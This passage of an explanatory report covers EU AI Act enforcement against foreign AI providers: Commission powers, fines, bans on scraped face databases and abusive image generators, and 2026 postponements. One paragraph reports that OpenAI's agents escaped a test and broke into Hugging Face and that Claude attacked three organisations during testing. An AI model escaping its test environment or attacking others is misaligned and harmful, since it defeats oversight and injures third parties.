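| If the provider opens an EU office | Pending cases move to a lead authority | Nothing changes |
| Strongest order | Ban on using data about people in its country | Withdrawal of the model from the EU market |
| Maximum fine, turnover of €50 million | €20 million | €15 million |
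| Maximum fine, turnover of €5 billion | €200 million | €150 million |

The AI Act's biggest improvement is the Commission's power to evaluate a model. A data protection authority testing a foreign chatbot sees only what any user sees, and can demand more only where personal data is involved. The Commission can ask for access to the model to find out whether the model can break into computer networks, and its experts can do this from Brussels.

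The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which points out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results.

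### How the Commission has used them

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler infers from the requests that the AI Office expects foreign providers to have a representative by now. He is a founder of Prighter, the Viennese firm that became DeepSeek's GDPR representative and also represents model providers under the AI Act.

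The European Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models to explain how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and how much access they give outside evaluators. It sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies, so it is unclear whether any lacks an EU office. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

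The most serious matter so far concerns two incidents that became public in summer 2026. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission asked both companies for details in October. In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed.

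News reports in October already called this an investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has not announced any evaluation, order or fine under these powers.

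The companies have a serious legal defence because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to them.

The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that arise from developing them, as well as from selling and using them. That argument is strong if the model was already on the EU market when it escaped, but much weaker if the company had never released it, because the Article 55 duties would hardly have begun to apply.

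OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish subsidiaries and many European customers, so the outcome of the case will be a poor guide to cases against providers that have neither.

### What central enforcement solves

The Garante lost its OpenAI case because OpenAI opened an Irish office before the Garante had reached a decision. That can't happen to the Commission, because its power over general-purpose models under the AI Act does not depend on where the provider has an office. The Commission can also fine a company without thirty authorities each having to establish the same facts.

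*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. ChatGPT and DeepSeek's chatbot should fall into this group. The AI Office can accept binding commitments from these companies and fine them up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day they fail to comply. If a national authority asks it to act, it has four months to say whether it will, but no deadline for finishing the case.

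National authorities remain responsible for supervising a companion app that runs on another company's model. A provider might therefore be able to change its regulator by changing its model, and the Act has no rule for a provider that does this during a case.

The AI Act gives national authorities a better way to extend a decision to other EU countries than the GDPR does. Under Article 79, an authority that restricts a dangerous or banned AI system must inform the authorities in other EU countries. If nobody objects within three months, or 30 days for a banned practice, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the system too. By contrast, the Garante's 2025 order against Clothoff, the fake-nude site, had no effect outside Italy.

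The Act also gives authorities powers from an EU regulation on product safety checks. Where nothing else would remove a serious risk, an authority can order a company to take down online content and, if it refuses, require internet companies to restrict access to the site. The AI Office has the same powers for the systems it supervises. These powers could be very useful against an operator in the British Virgin Islands who never answers letters, but they cover only breaches of the AI Act, so the Berlin commissioner could not have used them to stop DeepSeek from sending data to China.

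### What it leaves unsolved

The AI Office's officials may inspect business premises only if they are "located in the Union", so, like the Garante, they cannot search an office in Hangzhou. American courts would probably refuse to enforce a fine imposed by the Commission, as they would a GDPR fine.

The Commission should find it easier to collect fines inside the EU, though. Under the EU treaties, its decisions imposing a payment are enforceable in every member state. If a provider has paying customers in Europe, the Commission could therefore try to seize its app store revenue in Ireland without the help that Italy would need from the Irish authorities.

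A provider that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it effectively by blocking European users, but withdrawal works badly for an open-weight model because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Regulators can still act against European companies that use such copies. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where people may use its model, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market counts as the model's provider. It then has the developer's duties, including documentation that it may be unable to write because it did not train the model.

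### The ban on scraped face databases

Article 5(1)(e) bans selling, putting into service or using AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of pictures from the internet or CCTV. Collecting pictures of one particular suspect is targeted and therefore allowed. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and it describes almost exactly what Clearview does.

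No authority seems to have applied the AI Act's ban to Clearview, probably because of the Act's territorial rules. If Clearview has no EU customers, as it says, it places nothing on the EU market and nobody in the EU uses its output, so Article 2 does not seem to cover it. An authority could argue that a database containing millions of Europeans is a sufficient connection, but Article 2 does not mention the people in the data as a ground for covering a provider. Data protection law is therefore the stronger basis for a case against Clearview, even though the ban fits the company well.

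The ban makes it harder for Clearview to return. If a police force in Athens bought searches, it would be using the output in the EU, and the Greek authorities could act against both Clearview and the police. The police might argue that they only search the database and do not create or expand it, but that seems a weak defence when Clearview adds new pictures every day.

The maximum fine for breaking one of the AI Act's bans is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €700,000 under the AI Act, compared with €20 million under the GDPR. The lower cap favours the sort of small operator that runs fake-image sites.

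Since 2 December 2026 the Act has also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers sites built for this purpose and general image generators that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. An authority acting against Clothoff no longer has to argue about the legal basis for using a photograph, but it still has to find the operator.

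### Who enforces the bans

According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, share enforcement of the AI Act. The AI Office has sole responsibility for some systems. For most others, including face databases, each member state chooses its own authority.

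Data protection authorities enforce the AI Act only where their country gives them that role. The French government proposed in September 2025 that the CNIL should enforce the ban on scraped face databases. Italy instead made its national cybersecurity agency the main enforcer of the Act, so the Garante, which has more experience with foreign AI providers than any other authority, must still rely mostly on the GDPR. For high-risk systems in policing, border control and the courts, the Act requires countries to choose their data protection authority or a similarly independent body.

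Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact. By March 2026 only eight had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing reported by the Chinese business news site Yicai.

### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The amending regulation blames late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities for the delay. It changes these dates:

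| Rule | Old date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
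| National test environments for new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The delay covers all of the Act's section on providers' duties for high-risk systems, including Article 22. Until December 2027, a foreign company that sells credit-scoring software in the EU does not need a representative under the AI Act or have to meet the Act's rules on data quality or human oversight. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions remain the main protection for someone whose loan application the software rejects. Even after that date, a system that was already on the market has to comply only if its design changes significantly or public authorities use it.

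The amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. They also kept the original Act's deadline of 2 August 2027 for providers to bring models released before August 2025 into line. These include R1, the model that prompted the Italian ban, which DeepSeek released in January 2025.
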